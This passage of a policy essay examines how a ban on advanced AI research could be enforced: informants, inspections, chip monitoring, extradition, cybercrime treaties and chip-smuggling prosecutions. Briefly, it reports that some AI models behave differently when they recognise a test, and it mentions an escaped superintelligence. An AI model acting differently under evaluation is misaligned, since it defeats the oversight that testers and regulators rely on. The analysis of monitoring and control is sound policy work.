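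He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects. A whistleblower can reveal work that no satellite could identify, such as a project inside a military base. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stop people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues also consider cash rewards, like those the SEC pays, but warn that governments may see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country.

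In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes one of the tools most ready for use, because they need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal those people are, so a small group of believers could easily avoid detection. The programmes intrude little on privacy because the authorities do not have to watch anyone, though a malicious report could lead to a search of an innocent person's home.

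Interviews put more pressure on people who would not come forward. Under the treaty, American and Chinese officials could question researchers who used to do the forbidden work or now work in related fields, and each researcher's own government could oversee the interview. Officials might notice that two colleagues tell different stories, or that an expert cannot explain what he has done since the ban. But they would miss people who lie well, and many people would have to account for their working lives when nobody suspected them of anything.

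Scher suggests lie detectors as an additional check, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 researchers belong to covert projects, and that a test catches eight of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 1,007 people, 999 of them innocent. Investigators could use such a result to decide whom to look at next, but not as proof of guilt.

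Search warrants produce better evidence. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, as Scher points out, so a search of the right office or computer is likely to find something, but it is hard to know where to look. Searches are also intrusive, because a researcher's laptop holds private messages as well as code, but they affect few people if judges require evidence before approving them.

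The draft treaty adds challenge inspections for suspected sites in member countries. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of an order, and officials may watch the site in the meantime. But the United States and China would both have to approve every inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, with no right of refusal for the host, but none has ever used it.

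### Watching known companies and declared chips

An established AI company would still have skilled staff and large clusters after a ban, and could lawfully keep running its existing models. Scher proposes that auditors work full-time inside such companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor could notice a team whose work nobody will explain, or chips that are busier than the declared projects require, but would miss whatever employees did elsewhere. The company would also have to show its trade secrets to outsiders, who under the treaty would come from the United States and China.

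An AI system could read far more than a human auditor. In another of Scher's proposals, such a system would screen all of a company's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only signs of a violation, such as a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets better than human review, but software would check everything employees wrote. Inspectors would need to confirm that the review happened every time and that nobody could trick the system. The system would also miss any code that employees hid from it.

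The most elaborate tool is monitoring the chips themselves, which the treaty would require for every cluster above 16 H100s. Monitoring would begin with inspectors on site, who could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also read the code for larger training runs to check that it used only approved methods. A covert group could not easily test a secret method on a large lawful cluster, because the unfamiliar code would be evidence of a crime.

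This kind of monitoring does not cover undeclared chips, and much of the technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually rely on security features inside chips and on devices attached to them. But until engineers make substantial progress, determined cheats could probably get around both.

How much privacy people lose depends on what the inspectors examine. Measuring a building's electricity use reveals little about anyone. Training data can include medical records, so the treaty requires supervised access to it and a log of who saw what. The most intrusive proposal is to check whether people are using existing AI models to do forbidden research, because software would have to scan every user's questions and the model's answers. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses. If the law also required them to look for AI research, they would have to scan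 the private conversations of millions of people who have never trained a model.

Authorities are more likely to find a banned project if they combine several methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year informants have a 10% chance of exposing a project, intelligence agencies 20%, and chip records 30%. If the three are independent, the combined chance is about 50% a year, and a project has only a 3% chance of going undetected for five years. In practice, the methods would tend to fail on the same projects. A small, disciplined group has few members who might talk, sends few messages and owns few chips, so it could evade all three. Some projects would escape detection, most likely very small ones and those that a government protected.

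### How many people would the authorities have to watch?

Scher and colleagues estimated the number of people who matter by adding up the contributors named in the publications on six leading models, which came to 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list, and added estimates for wider groups. The last column of the table shows how many full-time officials it would take to interview everyone once a year, if each interview took two officials a day and each official worked 200 days a year.

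| Group | Estimated size | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A handful |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Tens or hundreds of thousands |

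Governments could easily interview everyone in the first two groups, and probably the third. Interviewing the larger groups would require a bureaucracy the size of a police force, and nearly all the people interviewed would have no connection to frontier research. If Scher's overall estimate of tens of thousands is right, the task would be manageable.

A list based on today's experts would also become outdated, because universities train new researchers every year. It might miss someone with an original approach to AI who has never worked at a leading company. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large efforts with many researchers and chips, but they accept that a project on a different kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware.

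### When AI systems do the research

These estimates assume that human experts do most of the work, but that may no longer be true by the time an international agreement takes effect. A covert project could then run with far fewer people, so fewer could inform on it. In the earlier example of a 50-person project, replacing 45 members with AI systems would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 64% to about 10%.

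Interviews and employment records would become less useful for the same reason. A person who had never worked in AI could run a system that had the necessary skills. Investigators would have to rely much more on finding chips, both those that run experiments and those that run the AI systems doing the research. Running a model takes fewer chips than training one, so a site that only ran those AI systems could be small.

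It is unclear how far a covert group could get this way. If progress depends mainly on large experiments, thousands of tireless AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, but if it depends mainly on good ideas, they could achieve a great deal on a small cluster. Scher notes that researchers disagree about which matters more and that the public evidence does not settle the question.

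Automation would also help the authorities in one respect, because a government can record everything an AI system does without violating anyone's right to privacy, as long as the system is not handling other people's information. Scher therefore sees fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring AI systems that do research than to monitoring human researchers. He suggests that the authorities could allow declared chips to run only approved models that cannot do forbidden research. But testers cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

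The safest course for supporters of a ban would be to stop such systems from being built. One of Scher's ideas is to limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. These limits would also make the model worse at helping with programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

It may already be too late for this approach. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic suggests this may no longer be true.

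### What would the surveillance cost?

A government that can search laboratories, question researchers and read their code can also use those powers against people it dislikes. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and leaks of sensitive information among the risks of his own proposals. In 1963 the FBI got permission to tap Martin Luther King's telephones by citing an adviser's alleged communist ties, then used what it learned to try to discredit him. Officials might likewise cite a ban on AI research to search the computers of a scientist who had criticised the government's AI policy.

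Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, giving between one and ten people unprecedented power.

That reply will persuade only people who think such a system could realistically be built. People who doubt that are being asked to accept a definite increase in state power to avoid a speculative danger. The argument also supports a worldwide ban much better than a national one, because surveillance of American researchers would not stop a company in another country from building the system.

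As safeguards, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Baker and colleagues propose technology that lets inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying data. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could use the monitoring equipment to shut down a rival's chips.

One rule in the draft treaty works against these safeguards. The treaty's central technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese state project would have good reason to wonder which rule the body would follow. The draft would be safer for informants if it explicitly exempted their names and other identifying details from the sharing rule.

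Leaving small-scale computing unmonitored protects the public most effectively. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes hobbyists, most university laboratories, and the small clusters on which researchers could have developed about half of Barnett's innovations. Monitoring those clusters would catch more banned research, but it would also put many more innocent people under surveillance. If dangerous training became possible on home computers, the authorities would have to monitor ordinary households to prevent it, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable whether or not it would work.

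## What can police do when the suspects or the evidence are abroad?

Investigators may trace a banned training run to a data centre in another country, rented by someone who is also there. They cannot carry out searches or arrests in that country unless its government agrees. Whether it agrees will depend largely on whether it has banned the same research.

### Claiming a case and making an arrest

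A state has jurisdiction over an offence if international law allows it to apply its criminal law to what happened. The most common ground is territory. If someone in Leeds operates chips in Dublin, part of the offence happens in each country, so both can claim jurisdiction. A state can also claim jurisdiction by nationality and prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad.

Some states also prosecute foreigners whose acts abroad have serious effects at home. American courts have used this ground against foreign cartels since 1945. It is harder to use against AI research, because a project that has not yet built anything has had no effects anywhere, even though a superintelligence that escaped control could harm every country. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the research threatens the state's security, a ground that governments use against foreigners who forge their currency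 or spy on them.

Universal jurisdiction lets any state prosecute a crime, wherever it happened and whoever committed it. It covers a few offences that nearly all governments condemn, such as piracy, genocide and torture. AI research is far from becoming one of them.

A country's right to prosecute someone does not give its police the power to arrest that person abroad. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled the following year that Turkey was entitled to prosecute him, but also that no state may use its power on another's territory without permission. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight to Marseille, Turkey would have had the same right to prosecute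 the officer, but its police could not have arrested him there without France's permission.

Since ControlAI's draft does not cover work done wholly abroad, a British researcher could move to Singapore and do the forbidden work there without breaking British law. Parliament could extend the ban to British citizens abroad, as it did for biological weapons in 2001. In the United States, courts presume that a federal criminal law applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so whether the Sanders-Casar bill applied abroad would depend on its wording.

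### How police get evidence from another country

Suppose detectives in London suspect that an engineer in Toronto is helping a British company with a banned training run. The training logs are on the servers of a Canadian cloud company, which deletes logs after 30 days.

The detectives would first ask Canada to preserve the data. Many countries have a contact point that handles such requests at any hour. The Canadian authorities would order the company to keep a copy, but the detectives could not read it yet. Countries often preserve data even if the suspected conduct is legal there, because preservation does little harm and they can still refuse to hand the data over.

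Police could then seek mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The British government would send the Canadian government a request describing the offence, the evidence wanted and the connection between them. If Canadian officials accepted it, they would ask a judge for a warrant under Canadian law. Officials could refuse the request if the conduct was legal in Canada, if the case seemed political, or if helping would damage an important national interest.

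The process can take months or years, and criminals use the time to destroy or move servers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026). A review group appointed by President Barack Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 25 training runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

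### Extradition and the rule of dual criminality

To put the engineer on trial in London, Britain would have to ask Canada to extradite him. Canadian police could arrest him, and a judge would check whether the request met the terms of the treaty between the two countries. A minister would usually make the final decision, and appeals could take years. If Canada surrendered him, Britain could normally try him only for the offences named in the request.

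Dual criminality is the rule that a person can be extradited only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. The two laws need not use the same name for the crime, but each must usually allow a sentence of at least a year. If Canada had not banned the research, an extradition request to Canada would fail however strong the evidence was.

The most famous failure of this kind began on 4 May 2000, when an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began infecting millions of computers around the world. Its attachment, once opened, ran a program that damaged files, stole passwords and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Investigators soon traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila. But the Philippines had no law against writing or releasing such a program. Prosecutors tried to use a law meant for credit card fraud, then dropped the case in August. A new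 law against hacking had taken effect in June, but it could not apply to what he had done in May. Because of dual criminality, the United States could not extradite him either. Twenty years later he admitted to a British journalist, Geoff White, that he had written the program.

The case shows that someone who has done harm in dozens of countries can escape prosecution if their own country has no law against it. A law passed afterwards cannot be used to punish what they have already done. Similarly, if a government banned AI research only after a project on its territory had alarmed its neighbours, it could stop the project but not punish the earlier work.

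Prosecutors can sometimes get around dual criminality by choosing a different charge. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite Ian Norris, a British former chief executive, to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time. But American prosecutors had also accused him of obstructing their investigation. Britain extradited him on that charge in 2010, and an American jury convicted him. A researcher whose work was legal at home might face extradition on a charge of defrauding a foreign chip supplier.

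A court may refuse extradition even when the conduct is a crime in both countries. American prosecutors accused Lauri Love, a British-Finnish activist, of breaking into the computers of the US Army, NASA and the Federal Reserve from his home in England. Hacking is a crime in both Britain and the United States, and a British judge approved his extradition in 2016. The High Court overturned that decision in February 2018. It applied a rule that lets a court refuse extradition if much of the alleged conduct took place in Britain and a trial there would be more just. It also found that extradition would be oppressive because of his poor health, including severe depression and a high risk of suicide. The judges urged British prosecutors to pursue the case, but no trial is known to have followed.

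An AI researcher who worked for an American project from her home in Suffolk could rely on the same rule. If both countries had banned the research, Britain could try her instead, though Love's case suggests it might not. Many states, including Brazil and China, also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Some will prosecute them at home instead, but only for something that is a crime there.

### What the cybercrime treaties offer

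The main treaty for this kind of work is the Budapest Convention of 2001. According to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), it had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, and 13 more states had invitations to join. Britain, France and the United States are parties, but China and Russia are not.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud. AI research is not one of these offences, so the convention would not support extradition for it. But members also agree to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime, including training logs, subject to the usual grounds for refusal. A later protocol would let police in one member state ask a company in another directly for a customer's identity. The protocol needs five parties to take effect, and in June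 2026 it had four.

The newer treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed it when it opened in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, according to the United Nations. By November 2026 it had 95 signatories but only three ratifications, Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. China and Russia have signed it, but the United States has not. The State Department told The Record in 2025 that it was still reviewing the text.

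Once in force, the UN convention could help with an AI case because members would share electronic evidence of any "serious" crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The American bill and the British draft both easily meet that threshold. FIRE's *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* warns that the threshold gives governments a reason to raise the penalties for criticising them, so that other countries will help find the critics. A legislature that wanted foreign help with an AI ban would have the same incentive to threaten long sentences, even though they add little deterrence. Extradition under the convention is narrower, covering only the offences the convention defines, and Vietnam will extradite on that basis only to members that do the same.

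The fastest way to get evidence from abroad is through an agreement under the American CLOUD Act of 2018. Police in a partner country can order data directly from an American company, without waiting for the US government to process a request, and American police can do the same in return. The first agreements, with Britain and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024. In the first two years of the British agreement, British authorities sent about 20,000 orders to American companies, while American authorities sent about 60 to British ones.

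These orders are limited to serious crime, and Britain may not use them to target Americans or anyone in the United States. British detectives could therefore get the emails of a suspect in Manchester from an American provider within days, but would still need mutual legal assistance to get those of an engineer in San Francisco. Britain also needs American permission before using the data as evidence in a case that raises free-speech concerns, as a prosecution for publishing a research paper probably would.

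### France's case against X and Grok

A French investigation of Elon Musk's companies shows how far police can get when an AI developer is abroad and its government objects. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened the case in January 2025 after a French lawmaker complained of biased algorithms on the social network X. The case grew when Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built for X, produced sexual deepfakes and posts that appeared to deny the Holocaust. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the suspected offences include complicity in spreading sexual abuse images of children.

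French police could act freely in France. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned Musk for questioning, according to AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026). In March, prosecutors also wrote to the US Department of Justice and the American financial regulator. Fortune (2026) reports that they suggested someone might have engineered the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock market listing. That could also be a crime in the United States.

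The approach does not seem to have worked. In April the US Justice Department refused several French requests, including one for help in compelling interviews with Musk and X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). In a letter first reported by the Wall Street Journal, the department accused France of using criminal law to regulate speech in breach of the First Amendment. The Paris prosecutors said they knew of no such letter, Sultan and Hummel (2026) reported in *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*. The United States refused even though dual criminality was no obstacle to at least part of the case, since sexual abuse images of children are illegal in both countries.

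Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend their interviews on 20 April. In May prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place both executives and three companies under formal investigation, the step before a possible trial. If the executives ignored another summons, a warrant could have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). At the end of August the head of the cybercrime unit, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026), so the judges had presumably not done so by then.

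France had more success in 2024 with Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, because he flew to Paris, where police arrested him. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thinks Musk was never likely to be arrested in the same way, because Durov is a French citizen and Musk is an American with his government's support. Uren still would not advise Musk to visit Paris.

The European Union can also penalize a company without arresting anyone. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking its transparency rules, and it could suspend the service temporarily. Such penalties put pressure on a company that wants European customers, but not on a covert laboratory that sells nothing. A country that tried to enforce a ban on AI research against an American developer could expect much the same response as France received, particularly if the charge concerned published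 work.

### One project in three countries

Banned research could easily span several countries. For example, a company in London could hire a Brazilian researcher in São Paulo to train a model on rented chips in Malaysia. Under today's law, nobody could prosecute them for the research itself. Police could act only if the project involved a crime such as fraud or chip theft.

If Britain were the only country to ban the research, and did so on the terms of ControlAI's draft, prosecutors would have to show that a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. The programming happened in Brazil and the computing in Malaysia, so the case would depend on what managers did in London. "Organisational" steps count, and a court might accept that choosing the goal, hiring the researcher and paying for the chips were a substantial part of the work, but it might not. The draft has a rule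 for people who direct British work from abroad, but no equivalent rule for people in Britain who direct work elsewhere.

If prosecutors overcame that problem, they could convict the company and its managers. Brazil could not extradite the researcher, because its constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens. A British court could order the company to hand over the weights and delete its copies in Malaysia, since the company would have the passwords. If the company refused, the court could punish it but could not send officers into the data centre.

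If Malaysia alone banned the research, its police could stop the training run immediately and seize the logs, but everyone who had planned the project would be out of their reach. The company could rent chips elsewhere and continue from its last saved copy of the model. If Brazil alone banned it, police could arrest the researcher and search her laptop, but the company could replace her with someone in Argentina.

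| Who bans the research? | What police could do without foreign help | What would remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Act only on other crimes | The research itself |
| Britain only | Charge the company and its managers, if enough of the work was in Britain | The researcher and the data centre |
| Malaysia only | Stop the run; seize chips and logs | The managers, the researcher and any copies abroad |
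| Brazil only | Arrest the researcher; search her home and devices | The managers and the data centre |
| All three | All of the above | Copies and colleagues in other countries |

If all three countries had a ban, Malaysia could send the logs to London and São Paulo, Britain could try the managers, and Brazil could try its own citizen. The countries would have to agree on which trial came first, because an acquittal in one country can prevent a trial in another.

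The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows countries to set different punishments, which could still obstruct extradition. If Malaysia set only a fine, the offence would fall below the usual extradition threshold of one year in prison, and a British manager who fled there might avoid extradition despite the treaty.

Two additions to the treaty would help. It could require every member to set a maximum sentence of at least four years, which would also make the offence "serious" under the UN convention. It could also copy the 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking, which requires a member that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory either to extradite him or to give the case to its own prosecutors. This rule leaves suspects no safe member state on paper, though a government can still prosecute half-heartedly.

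### Moving to a country without a ban

A company can avoid most of these problems by leaving before a ban takes effect. ControlAI's draft would come into force three months after royal assent, which would be long enough to copy the weights abroad, sign a contract with a foreign data centre and offer the staff new jobs.

Researchers in a permissive country could publish, raise money and recruit openly, so they would probably progress faster than a covert group of the same size. If a tenth of the world's previous research effort continued there, progress would be three to ten times slower than before, according to the formula used earlier. Scher and colleagues think a ban by the United States and China alone would probably hold for only a couple of years before the next closest competitor caught up.

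They expect those two countries to persuade nearly all the others to join. The treaty's members could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions and visa bans on countries that refused. ControlAI's draft would likewise require the British government to seek a worldwide ban that included measures to bring in reluctant states, and to plan for the possibility that someone abroad was close to building a superintelligence.

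Sanctions can freeze a company's assets and stop banks and suppliers from dealing with it. They work best against a company that needs foreign money and equipment, as a frontier laboratory does. Visa bans affect the staff, who may want to visit their families, attend conferences or move back one day. Governments can also try to keep chips out of the country where the company operates.

Executives who live in a permissive country risk arrest when they travel. BetonSports, a gambling company listed in London, took bets from Americans through an operation in Costa Rica, where this was legal. In July 2006, American police arrested its chief executive, David Carruthers, while he was changing planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. The company dismissed him and stopped taking American bets, and a judge later sentenced him to 33 months in prison. The arrest closed a large business that the United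 States could not raid. This worked because Carruthers flew through Texas and the British government did not fight his prosecution.

A powerful government may respond to the arrest of one of its citizens abroad by detaining foreigners. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted to try her on charges of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians nine days later and held them for more than 1,000 days. It released them in September 2021, on the day Meng flew home after a deal with American prosecutors.

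A small country that hosted banned research for profit would have trouble resisting joint sanctions from the United States and China. If the United States or China itself allowed the research, other governments could still arrest its researchers at their own airports, but they would have to expect retaliation, and sanctions might hurt their own economies more than they hurt the laboratories.

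## Can the law keep computing power from crossing borders?

A company that moves abroad to escape a ban still needs chips, and so does a covert project. Governments could make it a crime to supply those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and people who evade the rule can go to prison. The United States adopted the rule to hold back a rival, and AI research remains legal in both countries, but these controls are the closest existing test of whether criminal law can stop chips from crossing borders.

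### The offence and its penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a felony to wilfully export controlled goods without the required licence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The controls also cover re-export (sending the goods on from one foreign country to another). Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, which carries up to ten years, or conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries up to five.

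The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence. Its enforcement office investigates violations, usually with the FBI and sometimes with homeland security or military investigators. The Justice Department's National Security Division and the local US attorney then bring the case.

The list of controlled chips has changed repeatedly. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The department lifted that restriction three months later. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). At the same time, the Justice Department announced charges over smuggled H200s.

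### The main prosecutions

The first recent cases were fairly small. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, with violating the 2018 Act, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the shipments at about 1,600 H100s. In November prosecutors charged four people in Florida, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* values that case at about $3.89 million.

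Operation Gatekeeper, which the government announced in December 2025, was much larger. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with conspiracy.

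The biggest case became public in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China illegally within a few weeks in spring 2025. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the server maker Super Micro, which is not a defendant. He pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

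On 1 October 2026 the FBI and its partners arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of selling restricted servers to the Chinese government. He faces charges of export conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court his company received more than $176 million in 2024 as part of the scheme.

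| Case | Value of the goods | Highest maximum sentence | Known outcome, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | 20 years | Probably one guilty plea and a sentence of a year and a day |
| Florida, November 2025 | About $3.9 million | 20 years for each export violation | None known |
| Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | 10 years for Hsu; 20 for Yuan | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; sentences not known |
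| Super Micro defendants, March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | 20 years | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Lui, October 2026 | Over $300 million | 20 years | Awaiting trial |

The only known prison term from these cases is a year and a day, about 5% of the maximum. A federal court in California imposed it in June 2026, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The defendant was probably the Chinese national living in Southern California who pleaded guilty in January 2026 to exporting chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", as reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026).

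Punishment has also been slow. Most of Lui's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024. The scheme that Sun joined began around October 2023, but the court will not sentence him until September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Prosecutors can bring charges before any chips arrive. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* describes two server orders that fell through, but prosecutors still charged three people with conspiracy. A ban on AI research could likewise let prosecutors charge people who had agreed to supply a covert project, even if it had not yet received any hardware.

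### How many chips reached China anyway?

In an early estimate, the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Its researchers extrapolated from known cases, multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, but the researchers assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and that wide range explains most of the uncertainty.

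Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted these claims because courts have tested few of them and some chips may never have arrived. It then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the true total, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method counts sellers in China, much as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000.

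The first result depends largely on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Epoch chose its central value partly by analogy with tax evasion and with corporate fraud, about a third of which is detected, according to Dyck and colleagues. So the smuggling estimate is not independent evidence that the authorities catch a quarter of offenders.

Customs records provide some separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, though mismatched customs records can have innocent causes. At roughly $25,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 of these chips through Malaysia alone.

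### What share of China's computing power is that?

The 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled into China equal about a quarter of what it bought legally or made itself, so its lawful supply was around 1.2 million. Adding Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, about 35% of it smuggled. The smuggled share would be 19% under Epoch's low estimate and 57% under its high estimate.

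The share is smaller if the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch's 660,000 would be 24% of that. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 alone, with a median of 10%.

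Smuggling has been an important source of compute for China, but it has not brought the country close to the United States. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's stock, so including them all would raise China's share to about 8%.

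### Do the controls deter anyone?

These figures don't measure how many people the law deterred, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without it. Epoch estimates that smuggled compute roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from newer, faster chips. The increase is weak evidence that the threat of prison failed, because the H20 restriction also made smuggling more profitable in 2025 and most of the large prosecutions came later. Data for 2026 and 2027 would be a better test.

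The law can attract people to the illegal chip trade. Geng and Yang founded ALX Solutions shortly after the licence requirement began, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Suppose a dealer expects to make $1 million and faces a 25% chance of a year in prison. The expected sentence is three months, so the crime is worthwhile unless the dealer values a year of freedom at more than $4 million. The 20-year maximum sentence makes little difference if dealers expect courts to impose much less. Buyers in China have even less to fear, because selling the restricted chips is legal there.

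Export controls raise buyers' costs even when some chips are smuggled past them. Epoch reports that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets between half and two-thirds as many. If a laboratory's compute would otherwise quadruple every year, as in the scenario used earlier, having fewer chips would delay it by three and a half to six months. The delay would be longer for a laboratory that could not find enough chips at any price. Nvidia calls smuggling "a losing proposition", but it lobbies against tighter controls and has a commercial interest in saying so.

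The same amount of smuggling would be far more dangerous under a ban on AI research. China needs millions of chips to compete with American companies, so the controls can hold it back even if several hundred thousand get through. A covert project might need only 10,000. The chips already smuggled would be enough for 66 projects of that size, or for more than 40,000 clusters of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty would let people keep unmonitored.

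However, a worldwide ban would remove some of the smugglers' advantages. If China also restricted the chips, sellers could no longer advertise them openly there, and Chinese police could arrest the buyers. Other governments already help to some extent. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* in Tom's Hardware.

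### Do controls encourage China to make its own chips?

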